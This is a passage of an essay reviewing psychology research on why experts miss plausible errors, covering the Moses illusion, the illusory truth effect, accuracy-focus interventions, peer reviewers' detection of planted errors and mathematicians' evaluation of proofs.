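Confidence seems to be part of why people do or don't reconsider, since participants were more likely to change an answer when their initial confidence in it was low. In the first experiment, their average confidence in a hurried answer was 90 percent when they had answered a sound question correctly, 72 percent when they had fallen for a distorted one, and 40 percent when they had got a sound question wrong. People generally realise when they don't know an answer, but after missing an error they feel only a little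 less sure than usual.

In a third experiment, with 200 people, Beucler and colleagues compared strong impostors such as Moses with weaker ones such as Goliath. Under time pressure, people recognised 13.5 percent of the questions with strong impostors as faulty and 28.9 percent of those with weaker ones. With unlimited time, the figures were 30.1 and 47.2 percent. As partial matching predicts, people caught the more distant errors more often, but they still missed more than half of them, even with unlimited time.

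Beucler and colleagues conclude that a distorted question prompts two intuitions at once, the tempting answer "two" and a sense that Noah belongs in the story. The stronger one becomes the first answer, and the closer they are in strength, the more doubt people should feel. The evidence for this prediction about doubt is mixed. In the third experiment, people who fell for the illusion were about equally confident whether the impostor was strong or weak (74 and 73 percent).

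The researchers did not select participants for expertise, so any implications for experts are conjecture. Practice could well strengthen the correct intuition, and an experienced chemist may find "two helium atoms" jarring without consciously checking it. But practice also helps experts answer the actual question faster, and feeling that they have answered it correctly gives them a reason not to look again.

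### How knowledge can work against the reader

Some effects of expertise make an error harder to catch, and some of these would not occur in a reader who knew nothing about the subject.

#### Remembering what was never there

Experts can fill gaps from what they know, sometimes without noticing. In 2007 Castel and colleagues asked people to recall a set of teams from the NFL, the American football league. Football experts were more likely than novices to "remember" teams that had not been in the set. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, asked whether such errors mean that expertise damages memory. They showed logos to fans of the NFL and of the NHL, the ice hockey league, and tested which ones they recognised. Fans falsely recognised more logos from their own sport than from the other.

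Johnson and colleagues then compared hits and false alarms across different thresholds to separate sensitivity from criterion. The fans remembered logos from both sports equally well, but their criterion was looser for their own sport, so they were readier to say they had seen one of its logos in the experiment, whether or not it had appeared. Every logo was already familiar to them, and they couldn't tell whether the familiarity came from the experiment or from years of watching. With photographs of games, which they had no reason to recognise, fans remembered those from their own sport better than the others.

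This finding is about recognition, not proofreading, but the same confusion could easily affect someone reviewing a text. A doctor who reads a draft letter about a common treatment may later feel sure that it mentioned the standard warning, because she has so often seen the two together. A layperson wouldn't know to expect the warning, so he couldn't falsely remember it, but he also wouldn't notice that it was missing. The doctor's knowledge would help her spot the omission if she looked back at the letter, but could mislead her if she relied on her memory of it.

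#### Knowing the field and understanding the text

Readers can also mistake familiarity with a field for understanding of a particular text. In 1987 Glenberg and Epstein had students with training in physics or music theory read passages from both subjects. The students rated how confident they were that they could judge inferences from each passage, then took a test of that ability. The more expertise they had in a subject, the less closely their confidence about its passages matched their results. Glenberg and Epstein suggested that the students had based their ratings on whether they considered themselves physics people or music people, rather than on how well they had understood each passage.

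This doesn't show that experts are overconfident on average. A physicist may reasonably expect to do better on physics than on harmony, but she has the same expectation for every physics passage, so it can't help her notice the one she misread. Similarly, in a 2015 study by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, self-rated experts claimed to know invented terms, apparently because they relied on their general confidence in the subject instead of checking whether they knew each term.

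Confidence matters for catching errors because slight doubt seems to make people reconsider. If an expert's confidence comes from her standing in the field, the small drop in confidence that Beucler and colleagues measured may not be enough to make her reconsider. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment to compare experts with laypeople.

#### Errors that suit the expert's opinion

Experts also hold opinions about their subject, and validation draws on opinions as well as facts. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, gave people 56 claims, some true and some false, that supported different sides of 14 disputed scientific issues that matter to the public. One false claim in favour of biofuels was that biomass from Germany could already meet all of the country's fuel demand.

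In two experiments, with 73 and 50 participants, people made more errors when judging false claims that fitted their own beliefs. They also took longer to reject such claims correctly and to accept true claims that went against their beliefs. In a third experiment, 84 people did the spelling task that Richter and colleagues had devised. They were slower to say "yes" when a false claim contradicted their beliefs. When a false claim agreed with their beliefs, they were not significantly slower than for a true claim they agreed with, so the experiment did not detect the check that had slowed students down at "Soft soap is edible".

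Lack of knowledge could have caused all of these results, because people who know little about biofuels can rely only on their opinions. Abendroth and Richter therefore repeated both tasks with 226 people, measured what the participants knew about each claim, and found the same pattern.

This last result is most relevant to experts, though the participants were not chosen for their expertise. A specialist who has argued for a theory for twenty years knows it better than her colleagues do and believes it more strongly. She should find false claims that support the theory unusually easy to accept. She will probably notice false claims that contradict it, but she may also object to true ones.

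#### Text that leaves nothing to fill in

Knowledge helps only if readers use it, and some texts give them little reason to. In 1996 McNamara and colleagues gave secondary school students versions of a science text that differed in cohesion, meaning how explicitly the text links one idea to the next. Students who knew little about the topic learned more from the cohesive version. Students who knew more did better on questions that required deeper understanding after reading the less cohesive version, probably because its gaps made them work out the connections from what they knew, while the cohesive version let them read more passively.

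In 2007 O'Reilly and McNamara found an exception. Among college students who knew the subject, less skilled readers did better with the less cohesive text, but skilled readers did not. Skilled readers tend to explain things to themselves and draw inferences as they read, so they apparently did not need gaps in the text to prompt them. This suggests that cohesive text puts knowledgeable people at a disadvantage only when they read passively.

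Both studies measured how much readers learned, and neither used texts with planted errors. But readers have to retrieve what they know to work out a connection, and doing so makes them more likely to notice a wrong detail. A text that spells everything out requires less of this retrieval, which makes it pleasant to review but may also make it risky to review passively.

### Where the gains and the costs arise

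An example can show how these effects might combine. Suppose a cardiologist is reading a summary about a patient with an irregular heartbeat. One sentence recommends that the patient keep taking apixaban, keep his INR between 2 and 3, and see a kidney specialist. The INR target is an error because doctors use it for patients on warfarin, an older drug, and apixaban doesn't need one. INR measures how slowly blood clots.

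Both drugs are blood-thinning tablets that doctors prescribe to prevent strokes in patients like this one, and both can cause bleeding. A lay reader will miss the error because he has nothing to compare the sentence with. The cardiologist knows that the drugs differ in monitoring, and she probably recalls this easily, since it is a common reason for choosing one over the other. This is the best case for expertise, because she knows the fact, is certain of it and uses it every week.

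But "irregular heartbeat", "INR" and "between 2 and 3" also activate a pattern she has read many times, nearly always in correct sentences. The expectation that helps her read quickly also supplies much of the overlap that lets "apixaban" go unnoticed. The lay reader sees three unfamiliar terms, so no expectation hides the error from him, but he still can't spot it.

If the mismatch does make her doubt the text for a moment, she still has to act on that doubt. A reader who is unsure of the subject might look up the drug. The cardiologist has good reason to trust her first impression, which is usually right in her own field. She may use her knowledge to explain away the mismatch, by assuming that the patient has just switched from warfarin, and so miss the error.

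Whether she notices the error could depend on why she is reading. If she is deciding about the kidneys, the blood thinner is background to her, as the name was to people counting animals. If she is reviewing the man's medication, she will examine the pairing of drug and target and would be unlikely to miss the error.

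## When knowledge and a checking set of mind work together

Whether the cardiologist notices the wrong drug may depend on what she is reading for. The most direct tests come from research on the illusory truth effect, because researchers can choose what people do when they first see a false statement and later measure how much they believe it when they see it again. Several of these experiments suggest that readers use what they know mainly if they ask, on first reading, whether the statement is true.

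### Repeating a known falsehood

In 2015 Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition made false statements more believable, both those that most people could refute and those that few could. They estimated people's knowledge from earlier surveys and also gave each participant a knowledge check. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition sways only people who don't know the answer, so someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean should be able to read twice that it's the Atlantic without finding it more believable.

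This matters to reviewers because a professional report may state the same finding in its summary, body and conclusion, so the reviewer reads a false figure several times before approving it. The wording doesn't have to be the same each time. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found no significant difference between word-for-word repetition and repetition of the gist, though only 16 of their 366 estimates came from gist repetition.

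Small studies in this field tend to report larger effects. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues put the average effect of repetition at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than an equally credible new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect. The effect is small, and its size varied a great deal between studies. Researchers usually choose statements that participants probably can't judge, and Ye and colleagues did not include knowledge among the conditions they compared, so their average is weak evidence of how far repetition sways an expert.

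### Whether fluency or knowledge comes first

The 2015 study also compared two models of how people combine knowledge with fluency. In the first, which I'll call knowledge-first, people search their memory for the relevant fact and answer correctly if they find it, however familiar the statement feels. They rely on fluency only if the search fails, and they guess if fluency doesn't settle the matter. In the fluency-first model, people answer "true" straight away if a statement feels easy enough, and they search their memory only if it doesn't.

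Let K be the chance of retrieving the fact, F the chance that fluency decides, and G the chance of guessing "true". The probability of accepting a false statement is then

knowledge-first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency-first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

As a made-up example, suppose a reader retrieves the fact 80 percent of the time and answers "true" on half of their guesses, and repetition raises F from 10 to 30 percent. On the knowledge-first model, repetition raises the reader's acceptance of a false statement from 11 to 13 percent. On the fluency-first model, acceptance rises from 19 to 37 percent. For a reader who knows nothing about the subject, it rises from 55 to 65 percent on either model.

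The two models differ most for a perfect expert, who always finds the fact if she looks for it. She never accepts a falsehood under the knowledge-first model, but under the fluency-first model she accepts 30 percent of repeated falsehoods because she doesn't look for the fact in those cases. More training can't help her there, but giving her a reason to look might.

The fluency-first model fitted the answers better in 2015, which supported the view that people neglect what they know. Shechter and Klauer (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. They point out that in the original knowledge-first model, fluency and guessing lead to the same answers, so the data can't determine how much each contributes. The original models also assumed that people retrieve a fact equally easily whether the statement is true or false.

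The second objection is that a false statement is a poorer reminder of the relevant fact than a true one, because it overlaps less with what is in memory. Even a reader who recalls the right fact must notice that the statement conflicts with it. Shechter and Klauer add that in the 2015 study's knowledge check, people saw the true and false versions together and were asked which was right. This is easier than judging the false version alone, as a reviewer must, so the check may have credited people with knowledge they couldn't recall when they saw only the false version.

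Shechter and Klauer revised the two models and refitted them to seven existing datasets from six papers. Neither model fit clearly better. The researchers then looked for a case in which the models' predictions differ sharply. The best test is a false statement that people are sure is false. True statements don't help, because both models predict that people will accept nearly all the ones they know, repeated or not.

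The researchers wrote a true, a plausible but false, and an absurd version of each of 120 statements. In the first experiment, 198 people rated half of their statements for interest and then judged all of them true or false. Repetition increased acceptance of the true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, of the plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and of the absurd ones by 0.17. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even when the researchers let absurd statements differ in how fluent they were.

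In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. Some hints were helpful, and others had nothing to do with the statement. For example, before reading that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a student might see the helpful hint that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made students far better at separating true statements from false ones, but they didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, though this time it didn't fit well either.

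Fazio, Rand and Pennycook reached a different view of absurd statements in an earlier study, *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019). From a simulation and a preregistered experiment, they concluded that repetition raises belief at every level of plausibility. They too found the largest effect for ambiguous statements, but they attributed the difference to the way the task measures belief. If repetition always made a statement feel truer by a fifth of a standard deviation, acceptance would rise from 50 to 58 percent for an ambiguous statement, but only from 5 to about 7 percent for an absurd one, because far fewer people would be close to accepting it.

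Both groups found that repetition makes even absurd statements seem slightly more true, but they disagree about why the effect is smaller than for plausible statements. The dispute is less reassuring for an expert reviewer than Shechter and Klauer's title might suggest, because their best evidence that knowledge comes first involves obviously false statements. Plausible errors are harder to refute, and the older data, which mostly involve less obvious falsehoods, fit both models about equally well.

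### Judging truth on the first reading

If readers sometimes fail to use what they know, asking them to check whether statements are true should help. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports four experiments that tested this. In each, people first rated a set of statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of a larger set that included all the earlier statements. Half the statements were true. The researchers made the others false by replacing one detail with a plausible alternative, such as naming the leopard instead of the cheetah as the fastest land animal.

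The first experiment had 103 online participants and used facts that about 60 percent of people could recall. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), people who had first rated how interesting the statements were gave repeated falsehoods an average of 2.85 and new ones 2.69. People who had first rated how true the statements were gave repeated falsehoods 2.69 and new ones 2.74, so repetition did not raise their ratings.

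However, rating truth took longer than rating interest, at 5.6 seconds per statement against 4.1. The benefit could have come from the extra time or from a general suspicion of every statement, rather than from using knowledge. To test this, Brashier and colleagues added facts that almost nobody knows, such as the name of the twenty-first US president (Chester Arthur). Extra time and suspicion should help with these as much as with the cheetah statement.

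In the second experiment, 99 Duke University students first rated statements for either interest or truth, then judged statements "true" or "false" in the final phase. Students who had rated interest accepted 56 percent of the repeated falsehoods about well-known facts and 46 percent of the new ones. Those who had rated truth accepted 43 and 46 percent, respectively. With obscure facts, repetition raised acceptance in both groups, from 55 to 67 percent after interest ratings and from 51 to 56 percent after truth ratings. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but it was not statistically significant, perhaps because they used survey figures to guess what each student knew.

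In the third experiment they stopped guessing. After rating the statements, 68 students took a knowledge check with three options for each fact: the right answer, the false one from the statement, or "don't know". They got 44 percent right and chose "don't know" for 48 percent, which suggests that few of the right answers were lucky. These are the average truth ratings they gave to falsehoods:

| First task | Student knew the fact | Repeated | New | Change with repetition |
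|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | Yes | 2.95 | 2.66 | +0.29 |
| Rating interest | No | 4.07 | 3.93 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | Yes | 2.32 | 2.44 | −0.12 |
| Rating truth | No | 4.02 | 3.87 | +0.15 |

Only the students who had the knowledge and had begun by judging truth escaped the effect. The fall of 0.12 is too small to distinguish from no change. Knowledge didn't protect the students who had rated interest, and judging truth didn't protect anyone from falsehoods about facts they didn't know, presumably because they had nothing in memory for the question to bring up. This time the test for the combined pattern was significant.

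Students who rated truth scored the falsehoods they could refute 0.42 points lower on average than the interest group did, but those they couldn't refute only 0.07 points lower. If rating truth had simply made them more sceptical, they should have marked down every falsehood. The difference is better evidence than a catch rate alone, but the researchers analysed only the false statements, so it doesn't rule out that students also became readier to doubt true statements on subjects they knew.

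Everyone in these experiments judged truth in the final phase, so the students who had begun with interest ratings were checking for truth when repetition swayed them, but they had started too late. Reviewers often read a document once to get the sense of it and then again to check it. The results suggest that a false claim left unexamined on the first reading may seem slightly truer on the second.

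The fourth experiment put two days between the phases, and its 89 students gave much the same results. Students who had first rated interest gave an average rating of 2.87 to repeated falsehoods they could refute and 2.67 to new ones. Those who had first rated truth gave 2.52 and 2.61. Ye and colleagues write that the benefit of judging truth disappears after about two days, but in this experiment it was still intact at that point for facts that people know. Whether it lasts a week or a month is unclear.

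Correcting an error may work similarly. Brashier and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rapp and others in which people crossed out and corrected mistakes in a text, such as a claim that seatbelts make people less likely to survive a crash. Afterwards, they judged those claims less true. An editor who marks up a page may get some of this protection.

Judging truth first removed the advantage that repetition gives a falsehood, so people accepted repeated falsehoods only about as often as new ones. But people accept new falsehoods too. In the second experiment, students who had judged truth first still accepted 43 percent of the repeated falsehoods about well-known facts, although not every student will have known every one of those facts. So an expert who is unaffected by repetition can still miss an error the first time she reads it.

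### When there is nothing to know

Other researchers have repeated the main result with different materials. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, used true and false news headlines in two experiments with 575 people. Repetition made headlines more believable to people who had first rated them for interest, but not to those who had first rated them for truth.

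The finding that judging truth helps only people with relevant knowledge has held up less well. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, wrote claims about products from invented brands such as Yabu and Pulki, so nobody could know whether the claims were true. People who only read the claims believed the repeated ones more, but people who judged their truth on first reading rated repeated and new claims as equally true. This held whether most of the claims were labelled "Advertising" or "Study".

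Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in their meta-analysis. When people had judged truth on first exposure, the estimated effect of repetition was 0.10 standard deviations, which isn't clearly different from zero. It was 0.42 after unrelated tasks such as rating interest, and 0.47 after only reading or listening. Most of these studies used statements that people couldn't judge from knowledge, so knowledge can't explain the whole reduction.

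Ye and colleagues suggest other explanations. People may remember their first verdict and repeat it, or making that judgment may lead them to remember the statement as doubtful rather than as something they were told. Neither explanation requires knowledge of the facts. It is unclear why an initial judgment helped with invented brands but not with the obscure facts in Brashier's experiments.

For a reviewer, though, escaping the effect of repetition is useful only if it leads to better verdicts. The people who judged the claims about Yabu were no longer swayed by repetition, but they still didn't know which claims were true. A checking mindset can stop a layperson from becoming more credulous as a document goes on, but a reader needs both the mindset and the knowledge to identify the wrong claim from memory.

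### Money, motivation and warnings

An organisation that wants its experts to check more carefully might raise the stakes, for example by making them liable for errors. The most similar experiments offer people money for being right, with poor results.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested 321 people on a campus in Germany. Participants saw 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each and then judged 120 statements, half of them repeated. One group could earn up to €12, gaining 10 cents for each right answer and losing 10 for each wrong one. Another could earn up to €6, and a third received no bonus. All three groups accepted repeated statements more often than new ones, with overall averages of 63 percent and 51 percent.

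The money made people try harder. The best-paid group took about 4.2 seconds per judgment, and the group without a bonus took 3.8. But accuracy was 52.1 percent in the best-paid group and 52.5 percent in the unpaid one. Both figures are barely better than chance, which limits what we can learn about experts from the experiment. These people knew almost nothing about the statements, so they had little knowledge to draw on when they tried harder.

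Two other studies used easier material. Nieman Lab reports an experiment by Brashier and David Rand in which more than 1,100 people fell for easy falsehoods even though they were offered money for correct answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach add that the payment depended on one judgment, picked at random from 16, and that the researchers kept reminding people about the payment. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* describes a test in which 668 people read false claims that contradicted common knowledge. Half of them received instructions meant to motivate them, but the instructions made no difference, and repeated claims seemed truer to both groups.

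One possible reason is timing. Speckmann and Unkelbach told participants before the first phase that they could earn money later, but explained the payments only after participants had seen the statements. If the first reading matters as much as Brashier's experiments suggest, most of the harm had been done by then.

But timing can't explain why a bonus of the same size had so little effect in Speckmann and Unkelbach's Moses experiments, because participants there knew about the bonus while they were reading the faulty questions. The researchers estimated that they paid about €4 for each Moses answer avoided.

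I think paying people to be right motivates them without showing them what to examine. Someone paid to answer the Ark question correctly will think harder about the number of animals, because the question asks for that number. Rating a statement for truth, however, requires judging the whole claim. This fits Kamas and colleagues' finding that asking people which sea Moses parted helped them more than telling them to watch for errors.

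General warnings don't seem to do much either. Brashier and colleagues told all their participants that some of the statements were false, but those who then rated the statements for interest still went on to believe the repeated ones. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect of repetition was 0.34 standard deviations with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without, but the difference was not reliable after they adjusted for the other conditions. Some individual studies have found a clear benefit, but a line at the top of a document saying that it may contain errors is probably a weak safeguard.

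Telling people which statements are false works much better. In studies that did this some time after the first reading, people later believed the repeated falsehoods less than new ones, though only seven estimates support this. Nobody can give a reviewer this information in advance, because supplying it is her job.

### Leaving the page

All of these experiments asked people to check statements against their own memory. Professional fact-checkers work differently, and Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, then education researchers at Stanford University, compared their methods with those of scholars. For *Lateral Reading*, first circulated in 2017, they watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites while thinking aloud.

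In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the field's main professional body, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and campaigns for socially conservative positions. Its name and website give little hint of this. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, as did about half of the historians and about a fifth of the students.

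The historians and students mostly stayed on the page, reading the article closely and considering its references, layout, logo and web address, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact-checkers glanced at the page and soon opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers also tended to read through the search results before clicking on any, while the others often clicked the first one. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time.

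Judging where a document comes from is central to a historian's training, so the result is striking. The historians seem to have read closely, as scholars do. That habit is useful when a text merits it, but on an unfamiliar website it meant spending several minutes on evidence that the site's owner had chosen.

These results do not show that checking habits beat subject knowledge in general. The historians were not experts on children's health, and a paediatrician would probably have recognised both organisations by name and needed no search. The groups were very small. The task was also to judge whether a source was trustworthy, which is different from finding one wrong detail in a trustworthy source. If someone had changed a figure in the Academy's article, a fact-checker who checked only the Academy's reputation would have missed it.

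Looking up individual claims would find such a detail, and it should work better than memory. Partial matching lets an error through because the reader compares it with a rough idea of the truth. Somebody who looks up the Ark story sees Noah's name and can compare it directly with Moses. This is close to the easier task that Shechter and Klauer describe, in which people see both versions and only have to choose.

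The drawback is that checking takes time. In Brashier's first experiment, rating truth instead of interest added about a second and a half per statement. At that rate, asking "is this true?" of each of 300 claims in a report would add less than eight minutes, though specialist claims would surely take longer than the statements in the experiment. Looking up each claim might take two minutes, or ten hours for the whole report. An expert can save some of that time by using her knowledge to decide which claims she needn't look up. But this relies on her sense of what she knows, and she is likely to accept a plausible error in her own field without looking it up.

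### Senior experts and long documents

Nobody appears to have tested the most relevant case, where senior experts are told to judge the accuracy of a long document in their own field. Peer reviewers come closest, since checking is part of their role, but researchers don't usually compare them with equally expert colleagues reading the same manuscript for another purpose.

The effect of such instructions is hard to predict. Senior experts may already compare claims with what they know, as the older adults did in Brashier's 2017 experiments, in which case the instructions would add little. But Cantor and Marsh's graduate students were already watching for errors and still missed some in their own subject.

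The truth-rating experiments also made checking unusually easy, because people had to rate each statement before moving on. The reader of a report can go to the next sentence without judging the last one, and probably will if she is following the argument. We don't know whether anyone can keep up a checking mindset for forty pages.

Good writing might be a further difficulty, because polished text is easy to read the first time, without any repetition. Brashier and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Song and Schwarz in which people were more likely to answer faulty questions, such as what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, when the font was easy to read, even though they knew that the story is about Jonah. Judging truth on the first reading counteracts the fluency that comes from repetition, but the experiments don't show whether it also counteracts the fluency of clear prose.

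A useful study would give specialists a full-length document from their own field with a few plausible errors planted in it. Half would mark every factual claim as true, false or uncertain as they read, and half would read the document in order to write a summary or make a decision. A knowledge test some weeks beforehand would show which errors each specialist was able to catch. The researchers would also need to count how many correct claims each group flagged. Brashier's result would carry over to expert review if marking every claim raised the catch rate only for facts the specialists had known, without many more false alarms. If false alarms rose as much as the catch rate, the instruction would only have made the specialists more suspicious.

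## Expert reviewers given planted errors

Peer reviewers have the two things that protected students in Brashier's experiments, because journals choose them for their knowledge and ask them to judge whether a manuscript is sound. Several teams have planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many the reviewers caught. Reviewers missed most of them, although few of the planted errors were the kind that produces a semantic illusion.

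### Trials at medical journals

In 1998 Baxt and colleagues planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a manuscript, and the reviewers missed about two thirds of the major ones. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two errors.

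Godlee and her colleagues tested whether reviewers catch more planted errors when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 errors caught. Signing makes reviewers answerable for their reports, so the result fits the laboratory finding that higher stakes do little for accuracy. One group didn't know it was in a study and did no better or worse than the others, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low scores.

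The largest trial took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited 609 of its reviewers. They took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised them by changing the titles and removing the names, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and they had three weeks for each one and the journal's usual guidance.

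In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. They found a smaller share of the minor errors, about one in five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other major error. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide which participants get which treatment; otherwise, the groups may differ from the start. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed out the bias, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about a study's context as ones that editors shouldn't rely on reviewers to find.

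Between the first paper and the second, some of the reviewers attended a one-day workshop on appraising trials and others received a package for teaching themselves. Trained reviewers then found more errors than untrained ones:

| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
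| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find at most one more of the nine planted errors. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Most reviewers who took the training had expected it to improve their reviews.

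Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which makes their gain harder to interpret. All three papers deserved rejection, so Schroter and colleagues measured how often reviewers caught real errors but not how often they objected to sound work. The training may have made reviewers better at telling sound methods from faulty ones, or it may have made them more willing to complain.

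Seniority doesn't seem to help much either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared survey answers from 306 experienced reviewers at a specialty journal with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the characteristics studied, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict better reviews. However, the ratings don't directly measure how many errors reviewers caught, and an editor who missed an error would not mark a reviewer down for missing it too.

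### Reviewers who stop early

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in an experiment in which reviewers received a paper with eight planted errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalls telling the BMJ that the paper had fatal flaws, listing three and offering to go through it more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. Richard Smith, the journal's editor at the time, has pointed out that none of the reviewers spotted more than five errors. Greenhalgh replies that many reviewers probably stopped, as she did, after reporting fatal flaws.

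If she is right, reviewers noticed more errors than the counts show. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. A reviewer who has found biased randomisation has little reason to add that a total in the abstract doesn't match the one in the results.

But Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who didn't, most of whom did not mention the biased randomisation. If stopping early explained the missed errors, the reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported fewer, because only they had found grounds to stop.

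This comparison is not a clean test, because a reviewer who notices many faults is more likely to reject. The rejecters could have reported many more errors than the others and still have listed only some of what they saw. But stopping early can't explain the low counts of the other reviewers, who made up at least 30 percent of those who read the first paper. They must have reported fewer than 2.58 of its nine major errors on average, because they did worse than the rejecters. Some of them had presumably judged the paper acceptable because they had seen so little wrong with it, so they are a poor guide to reviewers in general. A reviewer determined to list everything would probably have caught more than a third of the errors, but nothing in the trial suggests that she would have caught nearly all of them.

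The time reviewers spent also suggests that most of them wrote more than a hurried paragraph. The review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the BMJ trial averaged 117 minutes per manuscript and untrained reviewers about 109. Individual times varied widely, so some reviews may well have been as brief as Greenhalgh's.

How much early stopping matters depends on the purpose of the review. An editor deciding whether to accept a paper needs only one fatal flaw to reject it. An author revising the paper needs to know all of its errors, as does a professional correcting a document before using it. If a reviewer stops after naming three errors, whoever fixes them may believe the rest is sound.

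### Faults of method and false facts

Most of the planted errors in these trials were faults of method, which readers can't catch in the way they would catch Moses on the Ark. The sentence describing how patients were allocated may accurately report what the researchers did, but the reviewer has to recognise that this method undermines the conclusion. That requires an inference from general principles, whereas "two helium atoms" contradicts a single fact.

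The reviewers took no knowledge check either. Some who missed the biased randomisation may not have understood how it distorts a trial, while others may have understood but not thought of it while reading. The modest effect of a day's training fits either explanation, because a workshop both teaches people about randomisation and reminds them to look for it.

These trials also provide little evidence about domain experts. Schroter and colleagues worried that the papers might fall outside their reviewers' specialties, so they chose papers about medical records and communication, which concern all areas of health care. A dermatologist and a surgeon were about equally well placed to review them, but neither had the detailed subject knowledge that lets a cardiologist see that a target belongs to a different drug. The trials therefore can't show whether a specialist would catch more than a third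 of the errors in a paper on her own topic.

A reviewer from the paper's own specialty might have a particular advantage with errors of context, which Schroter's reviewers found hardest. A reader usually needs knowledge from outside the manuscript to notice that the authors have misjudged the need for a study or how it relates to earlier work, and a reviewer from another specialty wouldn't readily have that knowledge.

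Readers need less outside knowledge to catch discrepancies within a document, but they miss those too. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a test in which 260 readers missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. On average, each reader found about two. Frick and Schüler's readers did better with short stories, but a trial report is longer, and a reader would mostly have to compare numbers several pages apart.

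### Mathematicians and proofs

Mathematics ought to be the easiest field for telling whether an expert has missed an error, because a step in a proof either follows from what came before or doesn't. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The respondents disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

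These mathematicians work far above the level of undergraduate calculus, so ignorance of the subject can hardly explain the split. Some who accepted the argument may have overlooked a gap, which would fit their lower confidence, since the Moses illusion also comes with slight doubt. Others may have seen the gap and considered it small enough for any competent reader to fill. Pure and applied mathematicians may have different conventions about how much a proof can leave out. If so, their disagreement is about the criterion and is not evidence of who can see the gap.

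Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs than about computer-assisted or visual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62 percent accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39 percent a visual one, while more than 98 percent accepted each of two standard proofs. All of them rejected the fifth argument, which relied on examples alone.

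This result shows that mathematicians rarely raise false alarms about a sound proof of a familiar type. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because they can easily dismiss an argument from examples. None of the five arguments was a standard proof with one subtly wrong step, which is what an expert referee has to worry about.

Still, training clearly improves people's ability to judge proofs. Weber (2008) reviews earlier studies of people with less training. In one, 13 undergraduates majoring in mathematics read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of those had a legitimate mathematical reason. In another, 16 well-qualified high school teachers had serious difficulty evaluating proofs, and many were willing to accept flawed ones. Trainee elementary teachers often judged arguments by their form instead of their content.

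#### The classification of finite simple groups

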